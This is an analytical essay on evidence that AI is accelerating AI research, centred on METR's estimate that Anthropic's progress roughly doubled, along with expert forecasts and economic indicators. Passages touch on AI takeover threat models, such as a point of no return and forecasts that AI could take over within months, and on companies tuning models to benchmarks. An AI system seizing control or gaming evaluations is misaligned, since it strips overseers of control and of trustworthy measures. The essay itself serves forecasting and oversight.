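METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the earlier period, at least on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Not everyone on the team agreed with the central estimate, and those who did relied partly on the redacted evidence. If METR interpreted that evidence correctly, the estimate has more support than the public scores alone provide.

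### A larger model or a faster pace

Anthropic had reported a similar acceleration in April, in the system card (the accompanying technical document) for Claude Mythos Preview. Its estimate depended heavily on where the faster trend began. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, if the trend began with Opus 4.5, but from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3, if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6. The estimate was this sensitive because most of the evidence came from a single score, that of Mythos Preview.

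Mythos Preview also belonged to a new and larger class of models, so its score could have been a one-off gain from size. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, supported that explanation. It scored only 1 point above the old trend, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at the old pace.

The unreleased models are the main reason to doubt that size alone explains the faster pace. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could support a single step at Mythos Preview with no other change in pace, but that the internal models continue to improve at the faster rate. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. The later slope also matches the 28.8 points a year from April almost exactly, though it includes about half a year of further models.

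A mixture of the two explanations fits as well. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator dprkay (2026) replots METR's graph with both a jump at the Mythos class and a change of slope. The new slope is 1.63 times as steep as the old one, or 1.69 times if it starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which gives researchers time to benefit from using the model.

| Analysis | Acceleration |
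|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, a jump and then a new slope | 1.63 to 1.69 |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 |

This distinction matters for forecasting because a jump doesn't repeat until the company trains a still larger class of model. If dprkay is right, Anthropic gained about two years' worth of capability in a year, but its continuing pace is closer to 1.65 times the old one. The commentator's own best guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old pace.

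### The baseline and the benchmarks

The 1.4 figure, from the analysis that includes other developers' models, is the biggest public challenge to METR's central estimate. METR suggests two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its progress at the time, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would distort the comparison and could make 1.4 too low.

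Public data somewhat support the idea that Anthropic had a slow start. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, about when METR's baseline begins. The change coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist attributed the acceleration to OpenAI's models in a November 2026 criticism of METR's study, posted on the running comment page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). Anthropic's models show no such acceleration until late 2025.

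Including OpenAI's models therefore makes the baseline pace faster. If the leading models of all developers have also risen by 29 points a year since October 2025, a ratio of 1.4 implies that they rose by about 21 points a year before then, compared with 15 for Anthropic's models. Anthropic could have doubled its pace while the field sped up by much less.

Tuning could also have inflated Anthropic's recent scores. AECI includes some of the company's internal benchmarks, so optimising for them would raise its models' scores on the index. METR suggests that Anthropic tunes less than other companies, but Anthropic could still be tuning more than it used to. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores the least reliable.

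Even a genuine rise in the index may be weak evidence of progress on work that is hard to grade. In April, Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in three of four capability measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, based on a set of coding puzzles that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it, too little to rule out an acceleration. Still, METR had good reason to limit its conclusion to well-specified tasks, since research also involves deciding what to try.

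### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration was due to AI. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the earlier one. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67, which is close to the estimate of 1.7 by Lifland and colleagues. METR wouldn't have been surprised if progress were as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3 times as fast as before. With the same 80 per cent share, AI would multiply the pace by 1.2 in the first case and 2.1 in the second.

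The public evidence for a large contribution from AI is mostly what employees told METR. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. Staff also reported very large gains in their own productivity, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Some described "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon make important contributions to training on its own, but METR found that it couldn't yet do so in the most important parts of training.

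These reports make it plausible that AI is speeding up research, but they don't yield a figure of 80 per cent. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the unredacted version, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for the attribution. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher favoured a factor other than AI, which is redacted in the published report.

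The timing weakens the case that AI caused the speedup. The faster trend starts in October 2025, before Anthropic released Opus 4.5, and a model can't speed up the research behind models that already exist. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people responsible told Anthropic in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly.

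METR deals with this by explaining the start of the acceleration separately from its continuation. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. This is possible, but if the pace was steady over that year, the other factors must have faded at about the same rate as AI's contribution grew, which would be a coincidence. If the pace instead rose during 2026, as dprkay suspects, there would be no coincidence to explain, and the current pace would be above the year's average. With only a few models a year, it may not be possible to tell a steady pace from a rising one.

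METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. The little that outsiders know is consistent with this. Greenblatt guessed in April that Mythos Preview had taken about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train, which is roughly in line with the long-run trend in training compute.

METR's public statement about training compute doesn't cover compute for experiments. Tadepalli's argument that AI's share could be below half depends on experiment compute having grown in proportion to researchers' productivity. Figures on the growth of Anthropic's research compute before and after October 2025 would test that assumption directly.

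Hiring is another possible explanation for the speedup. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it. One called it the biggest factor, and the other put it among the top two. But the old trend already includes staff growth, so hiring can explain an acceleration only if Anthropic began to hire faster or better than before. METR saw the headcount data and still guessed that AI was responsible for most of the change.

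The most interesting alternative comes from nostalgebraist, who sees the same pattern at two companies a year or more apart. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when large-scale reinforcement learning produced the first reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents, which weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's slope roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second doubling to the first, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as it did originally. But each company has doubled its pace only once, so Anthropic may just have benefited from reinforcement learning later.

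METR's finding on training compute doesn't refute this, since a company can devote more of its training to reinforcement learning without increasing its total training compute any faster. But Anthropic already had reasoning models well before October 2025, so anyone making this argument has to explain why the benefit arrived so late. METR also saw data on reinforcement learning and the compute used for it, so it was in a better position than any outsider to notice such a shift, although it couldn't publish what it saw.

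The two explanations lead to different expectations for 2027. A company can't keep raising the share of training it devotes to reinforcement learning, and dprkay suspects that the share is already too high to double again. On nostalgebraist's account, the pace should then level off or fall. If AI is the main cause and is still improving, the pace should keep rising unless limited compute or harder research problems slow it.

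### What Anthropic has said

As Cotra describes it, the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which overall capabilities improve, compared with the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The doubling must also be plausibly attributable to AI doing AI research rather than to growth in compute or other inputs.

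The company's statements have moved steadily closer to that threshold.

| 2026 | Where Anthropic said it | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview system card | AI multiplies overall progress by less than 2, and 2 would take about ten times the uplift |
| August | Risk report, public version | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Risk report, private version | Central estimate just below 2, but more than 2 is plausible |
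| September | Opus 5.5 system card | A speedup of at least 1.5 |
| November | Share-offering document | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |

The change between April and August is larger than it looks. Anthropic's models improved over that period, but the productivity gains its staff reported did not rise tenfold. The company must therefore also have changed its view of how productivity translates into progress, or begun to rely on other evidence.

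Unlike the public version, the private version of the August report said that Anthropic might already have passed a factor of 2 overall, although Anthropic considered its central estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates, yet "not yet" implied to the public that the threshold still lay ahead.

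METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold gives notice that research is accelerating and doesn't imply that the current models are dangerous. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking this stage, in which AI substantially speeds up research but can't yet fully automate it.

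Cotra goes further and concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Her conclusion fits the central estimates, which are that the pace has roughly doubled and that AI probably caused most of the increase. It also fits the threshold's wording, which requires only that the acceleration be plausibly attributable to AI. Anthropic would not meet a stricter threshold that required AI alone to double the pace, because AI's own contribution is estimated at a factor of about 1.7.

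The baseline could also change the answer. The policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compared the current pace with a 19-month average that may have been slow for Anthropic. If the company had earlier sustained 20 points a year, it would need 40 to meet the condition, well above the current 29. The same scores can therefore be used to defend both Anthropic's "imminently" and Cotra's "already".

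Better measurement is unlikely to settle soon whether the pace of progress has doubled. METR had eleven weeks of unusual access and still couldn't rule out a speedup of 1.3x or 3x. A company that waits for clear evidence of a doubling may not get it until long after the doubling has happened, which is a good argument for acting on an estimate close to 2x.

### One company and the field

Anthropic isn't a random sample of AI developers. It asked for the assessment, its slope rose later than OpenAI's, and the acceleration falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies. Some of its gain may have come from catching up. But its models are now among the best in the world, so its current pace matters for the field even if its acceleration overstates the field's.

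OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI, but less about how much it helps them. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had done less work than humans. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. By November, some were using up to $23,000 worth, according to Udinmwen.

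These figures measure input. OpenAI's researchers also each ran more experiments, and August was the highest month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's compute had grown a great deal too. OpenAI wrote that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't keep up with such figures, and it didn't estimate that pace. People still set priorities, and high-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

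Google DeepMind has disclosed less. Naam found data on internal work in the model card for one of its Gemini 4 models and compared them with OpenAI's. His ratios imply that agents could handle tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80 per cent success rate. Those numbers suggest that reliable automation of research is still some way off at both companies. They don't contradict METR's estimate, because they describe how much agents can do alone, and researchers can work much faster even with agents that need frequent correction. Naam's analysis also contains hardly any data from Anthropic, which he blames on the company's secrecy.

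OpenAI could provide the best test of whether AI caused Anthropic's acceleration. Its researchers have used agents heavily since the summer, and it had already switched to reasoning models in 2024. If agents can double the pace of progress, OpenAI's trend should steepen a second time. nostalgebraist sees only one break in OpenAI's public scores so far, but Anthropic's public scores also showed less acceleration than its internal ones. In November OpenAI published a second disclosure, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), which includes its own version of the Epoch index. Scores on that index for OpenAI's unreleased models, dated by when staff first used them, would allow the same comparison of slopes that METR made at Anthropic.

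## Expert judgement on what a research speedup leads to

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Such a speedup will lead to transformation only if automated research keeps making AI much better and much better AI changes life outside the companies that build it. Nobody has observed either yet, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. Most systematic attempts to collect expert judgements date from the summer of 2025, before Anthropic's acceleration began.

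### Two conditional forecasts

In a pilot survey published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions) how likely a threefold acceleration in AI progress was, and how likely extreme social effects would be if one occurred. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

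| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats people at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme social events | Above 18% | Below 0.5% |

If AI succeeded at month-long projects, the surveyed experts and the superforecasters would give similar estimates of the chance of an acceleration, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their minds. They would learn little from AI beating people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, since many already expected that by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would still be much more sceptical.

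A chance of about 20 per cent seems low for a world where AI outperforms researchers on month-long projects. The deadline probably explains part of it. If AI reached that level late in 2027, after a year of progress at the old pace, five years' worth of progress would have to happen in 2028. Someone could consider that unlikely even if they expected automated research to speed up AI progress enormously.

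Experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about social effects. The experts put the probability of extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, at 18 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.5 per cent. When asked to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. Doubling both forecasts, for example, would give 36 per cent and 1 per cent. The superforecasters treated an acceleration as evidence of upheaval, but their forecast started so low that it remained low after the increase.

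Most of the experts assumed that a threefold acceleration would mean AGI had arrived and that AGI would massively change energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether it would mean AGI, and they expected physical and technical barriers, and human intervention, to limit the effects. Their low forecasts don't rule out transformative AI, because even the industrial revolution never doubled the world's energy use in a single year.

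METR calls the results only suggestive. Only five of the eight experts had a relevant degree or machine-learning research experience. On several questions, participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing a few participants could have changed the medians a lot.

Forecasters' record on AI gives some reason to adjust the first row of the table upwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a larger survey from late 2025, in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. But this error about a benchmark doesn't show that the superforecasters were also too cautious about energy or disasters, where there is almost no record to check.

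### Researchers inside and outside the companies

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that automation would amplify every other risk. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

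Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, so at least 11 of the 20 who ranked automated research among the top risks also had such doubts. Their concern is weaker evidence for a transformation than it may appear, because people can reasonably worry about an outcome they think unlikely.

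Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen progress prove objections wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where someone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

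AI company staff and academics both have reasons to be biased. The companies attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and bold claims help the companies raise money. Academics may hesitate to voice a belief that could cost them funding, and they see less of the companies' unreleased work. The disagreement alone therefore doesn't show which group is better informed.

The interviewees focused more on coding ability than on research speedup. When asked what would change their minds, they mentioned coding ability eight times and productivity uplift three times. One of those who favoured uplift thought the most useful step would be to measure it directly at the leading companies.

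Of the 20 researchers with a clear view, ten expected companies to keep models that can accelerate AI research for internal use, and four expected a public release. The other six thought it would depend on the company or on government. If companies do keep these models internal, a large research speedup could occur well before the public sees much effect.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found ten of their 25 participants through professional contacts and referrals. Researchers who already took the subject seriously were probably more likely to accept. Forethought's five interviews about computing power had a similar weakness.

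### Why evidence may not settle the dispute

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society to discuss automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. The two camps often talked past each other because they had different models of how automation works.

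| Model | What happens as AI takes over research tasks | The role of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each advance speeds up the next and helps remove bottlenecks | Falls towards zero |
| Fizzle | Automation rises, but each advance yields too little to sustain the acceleration | Shrinks, while AI's abilities level off |
| Amdahl's law | The steps AI can't do limit the overall pace | Stays large |
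| Expanding pie | Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | Stays central |

A modest research speedup is compatible with all four models. Toner and colleagues found that each camp could also explain away evidence against its view. If an AI system struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics can conclude that it lacks general intelligence, while those who expect rapid progress can blame poor software tools. If AI takes over more research tasks, those who expect rapid progress see momentum, while sceptics reply that AI is taking the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and will soon run out of them. Progress would look the same under either view until it reached a bottleneck.

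Some observations could still distinguish the models. Records of researchers' time should show them moving into new kinds of work if the expanding-pie model is right, whereas the explosion model predicts that people will have less and less to do and that the speedup will keep growing as AI improves. But the clearest evidence may come too late to act on. CSET's participants disagreed widely about how likely an explosion was, but they broadly agreed that it was possible and that preparation should start now.

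METR's study of Anthropic was an early test of whether evidence can change experts' minds. Davidson argues that it rules out the strictest views of how much bottlenecks limit research, but that compute could still become a limit later. On Redwood Research's assumptions, METR's estimates imply a research speedup of about 2. That is the most that extra research labour alone could achieve if labour and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so such a strict limit is hard to believe unless growth in experiment compute accounts for part of the speedup.

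Davidson also argues that people who doubt AI caused the acceleration should still consider an explosion more likely. He reasons that if extra labour from AI didn't speed up progress, a given amount of research must be producing more than expected. This argument is only partly convincing, because a one-off gain from reinforcement learning or extra compute for experiments would be weak evidence about the returns to later research.

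### From AI research to other work

An AI system could be excellent at AI research but poor at running a factory or developing a drug. Some of CSET's participants thought it obvious that AI capable of automating AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others expected companies to need costly new data for each field.

Toner and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to two questions. The first is how many examples an AI system needs to learn a new task, known as its sample efficiency. The second is how much a field depends on serial experimentation, where researchers need the result of one trial before they can design the next. AI that learns from few examples and can practise in simulation might move quickly into other fields. Otherwise there would be a delay between automated AI research and its wider effects, which could give governments time to respond.

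They suggest measuring whether sample efficiency improves as AI research becomes more automated. This would complement research speedup, which shows that AI is improving faster, because rising sample efficiency would show that the improvement is likely to matter outside AI.

Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of AI progress and the speed of adoption as separate disputes. They think adoption will be particularly hard to forecast from present data. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but widespread use of a product doesn't mean that firms have reorganised around it. The lack of clear gains in national productivity is compatible with either slow adoption or the early stages of a transformation, since electricity took decades to produce measurable gains.

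### Broad automation instead of research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to transform the economy, perhaps making it grow at least ten times as fast as today. But in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that most of this growth will come from AI doing ordinary jobs.

They estimate that research and development of all kinds produced only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, and that about half came from giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings. They put the elasticity of output with respect to labour at 0.6, about five times the elasticity for research. Doubling all labour would therefore raise output by about 52 per cent, and doubling research by only about 9 per cent.

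That comparison understates the case for research, because the research workforce is so small. By Erdil and Barnett's figures, the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If enough AI workers to double the general workforce did research instead, they could increase research labour about 21-fold. With Erdil and Barnett's elasticity for research, this would eventually raise output by 44 per cent, close to the 52 per cent from ordinary work. With a higher elasticity of 0.3, which they also consider, output would rise about 2.5-fold. Shortages of equipment would reduce both research figures. Research's small share of past growth therefore isn't enough to dismiss it, though the calculation doesn't show that research is the best use of AI.

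Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six required abstract reasoning alone. The rest required skills such as handling samples and directing long studies. They argue that by the time AI could do all 14 tasks, it would already have displaced workers on a large scale.

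AI research is an awkward case for this argument because nearly all of it happens on computers. Partial automation seems to have gone further in AI research so far than in most other work. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, whereas Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of coding agents on employment. However, Erdil and Barnett's prediction is about full automation. AI with enough judgement to run a long research programme on its own might well be able to do most office jobs too.

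If faster AI research produces the models that later take over ordinary jobs, research speedup will give an early warning even if nearly all the economic value comes from those jobs. Erdil and Barnett would reply that AI progress will come mainly from more computing power. METR found that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration, which is evidence against their view, though growth in experiment compute may have contributed to the acceleration.

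### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to matter a great deal, but gradually. Thompson (2026) writes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they group AI with electricity, the car and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing new methods, making useful products, and diffusion, when people adopt those products and adapt to them. A research speedup directly accelerates only invention. People with this view can expect rapid technical progress and still put economic transformation in the 2040s or later, according to Sarma and colleagues.

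In September 2026, responding to automation figures that Anthropic had just published, Narayanan argued that people can delegate tasks to AI without automating the whole process, and that automating the process needn't lead to faster progress or an intelligence explosion. He cited the precedent of software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers, new features arrive only moderately faster, and the benefits to users are unclear. He expects something similar in AI research, with people doing the work between delegated tasks because nobody can specify that work well enough to hand it over.

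He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. AI could make this worse if researchers who use the same models end up with similar ideas.

METR's judgement that AI was the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration is evidence against one part of this argument. Narayanan could reply that benchmark scores aren't the same as real progress, which he thinks becomes clear only in retrospect. None of the four sceptics (Narayanan, Kapoor, Erdil and Barnett) appears to have published a response to METR's study.

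Those who expect fast adoption argue that very capable AI, unlike electricity, could adapt to each organisation and solve its own deployment problems. Evidence from today's models can't settle this, because the argument is about much more capable ones. Even very capable AI might not overcome regulation or public opposition.

Slow adoption weakens the indicator most if transformation means economic change, because that change could come decades after a research speedup. It is much less reassuring about loss of human control. Narayanan himself thinks fully autonomous self-improvement could upset the balance between human and AI control. He considers such self-improvement a better target for regulation than the amount of compute a developer uses.

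### Changes of mind since November 2026

METR's study led several prominent forecasters to expect very advanced AI sooner. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and by 2030 he expects automated research to have produced AI at least as good as the best experts in every field. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year.

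Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half, and argues that people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, when the companies described their own pace of development. He also distinguishes the date when AI gains an ability from the date when it affects the physical world. METR's study is much better evidence about the first date.

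Other commentators doubt that even the first step will lead that far. A month before METR's study, Lambert (2026) wrote in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that he expected AI to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the resulting models dramatically different in nature. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion when METR's study appeared. That is a good reason to want the redacted evidence published, but it doesn't show that METR's estimate is wrong.

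The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano may have changed his mind the most. In 2018 he argued for a gradual takeoff, in which the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in one. That would require growth of about 19 per cent a year, which would be obvious. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, which would leave no time for a four-year doubling first.

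## Comparison with compute, benchmarks, revenue and GDP

In an old forecast, Christiano measured AI's arrival by the growth of the world economy, one of four common alternatives to research speedup. The table gives rough ratings of all five indicators on the four tests of a good leading indicator.

| Indicator | Changes early | Separates short timelines from long | Causal link to better AI | Measurable |
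|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research speedup | Yes | Only when large | Direct | Poorly, and mostly inside companies |
| Compute | Yes | Partly, because it leaves out algorithms | Direct | Well for hardware, poorly for experiments |
| Benchmarks | Yes | Until models saturate them | None | Well |
| Revenue | Fairly early | Partly | Pays for compute | Well |
| GDP | No | Only once the change is under way | Weak | Well, apart from revisions |

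Research speedup does best on causation and worst on measurement, and GDP is close to the reverse.

### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that GDP could change too late to be useful. He was concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risks. Better AI could cause both that loss and faster economic growth, but through different capabilities and after different delays. He compared forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures.

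He gave several reasons why the point of no return might come first. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive for that, but a political faction might still find it worth the money. Rival superpowers might also hoard their best AI instead of selling it.

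Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World GDP was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on this analogy and thought faster growth could also come before the point of no return. He claimed only that the two are loosely connected.

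One objection is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to take over the world, so growth should speed up at least a little before a takeover becomes possible. Kokotajlo replied that growth might not speed up noticeably until AI automates about 30 per cent of human tasks, and that by then it could probably cause a point of no return too. The 30 per cent figure was a guess, but AI now writes most of the code at leading companies with no obvious change in economic growth, which fits his view that useful AI can spread widely before its effect shows up in GDP.

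The case for GDP is much stronger if transformation means economic change, because GDP then measures the outcome itself and can't be too late to identify it. It is also hard to inflate. A company can tune a model to a benchmark or redact its internal figures, but it has little control over national output. Anthropic can merge eight times as much code without raising GDP if nobody buys more as a result. Kokotajlo conceded that GDP is concrete and easy to measure, but preferred to measure the right thing, even if less precisely.

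### Growth and productivity in late 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 per cent in the second (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The AI build-out contributed to this growth, which was above the average of 3.1 per cent since 1947. But growth had also reached 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 before falling to 0.2 per cent in the fourth. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reports a forecast of 2.9 per cent for the final quarter of 2026. One definition of transformative AI that Kokotajlo discusses requires economic growth to become ten times as fast, or about 31 per cent a year.

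Even the small rise in growth is hard to interpret. The government's first estimate for the third quarter, about four weeks earlier, was 3.4 per cent, so revisions could easily obscure an AI effect of less than one percentage point. Some of the growth also comes from building AI rather than using it. A data centre adds to GDP while it is under construction, whether or not its models prove useful. The economist James Hamilton notes in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that much of AI investment went to imported goods, which reduced its net contribution to growth.

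Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better guide to whether AI is helping people produce more. *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent that quarter, but by only 0.3 per cent in manufacturing. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (Bureau of Labor Statistics) gives the rise over the full year as 2.1 per cent. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper whose analysis mostly dates from June, finds that AI's effect on national productivity still appears small. Carollo, Crane and colleagues think most of the recent improvement has causes that predate generative AI.

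The clearest sign that AI may be raising productivity comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Its output per worker grew by 13.7 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7 per cent a year since 2010, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector has only 1.8 per cent of workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so it accounts for roughly 7 per cent of output. Its extra six points of growth would add about 0.4 points to national productivity growth. But some of the extra growth may not come from AI helping people work better. Data centres need few staff, so building more of them raises output per worker even if nobody works faster.

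Anthropic's models can therefore be improving twice as fast as before while national economic figures look fairly normal. People who expect research to speed up before the wider economy does would predict this pattern, but so would people who think the speedup will never matter much outside AI companies. GDP can't yet show who is right.

### Compute and its blind spot

Compute has an obvious causal role in AI progress, and its growth is easier to forecast than that of any other input, but its record as an indicator is mixed. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's assessment of Cotra's and Davidson's compute-based forecasts. Both forecasters were close on company spending and computing power per dollar, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, and the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Cotra had taken her estimate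 mainly from one paper about a single image-recognition task.

Over five years, improvement of 30 per cent a year makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient, while 200 per cent a year makes them 243 times as efficient. A forecaster who predicted the hardware perfectly but assumed 30 per cent when the true rate was 200 per cent would have underestimated effective compute by a factor of about 65.

Compute would also have been a poor guide to the acceleration of 2026, since METR doesn't attribute that acceleration to faster growth in training compute. Total compute is easy to measure, but companies publish little about how much they use for experiments, the use that matters most for research.

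The price of compute could add information that the quantity leaves out. Todd argues that if AI could do the work of a remote employee, companies would bid up the price of chips towards the value of that work. In the spring of 2026 an Nvidia H100 chip cost about $2 an hour to rent, and he thought the price could rise towards typical white-collar pay of about $50 an hour. Prices had just risen 30 per cent in four months, after falling about 30 per cent a year for a long time.

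Chip prices are public, and no AI company controls them alone. But a supply shortage or ordinary customers' demand for chatbots and coding tools would also raise them. A sustained rise would be good evidence that AI work is valuable, but weaker evidence that AI is doing research.

### Benchmarks

Benchmark scores change as soon as a new model exists, anyone with access to the model can repeat the tests, and the results don't depend on staff opinion. But benchmarks are poor tools for forecasting more than a year or two ahead. As *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out, nobody could forecast the scores of 2027's models when tests hard enough to challenge them didn't exist yet.

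METR's time horizon avoids this problem by comparing results across tests of different difficulty, but *How to game the METR plot* suggests that the metric's regular trend may be partly an artefact. It argues that, with the kind of curve METR fits, a model that solves one more task than its predecessor will almost certainly continue the trend, particularly when developers train for similar tasks.

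This explains why successive models might fall on a smooth line, but not why they keep solving more tasks at such a steady rate, so the doubling time is still informative. The most recent part of the trend is less certain. In the spring of 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, Understanding AI warned that an apparent acceleration in recent months might be a statistical artefact.

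Benchmarks also have no causal role, because a higher score doesn't make the next model arrive sooner. They measure ability, and the same ability might speed up research a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what else limits the work. A capabilities index is still the best evidence for many of a forecaster's questions about next year's models.

### Revenue

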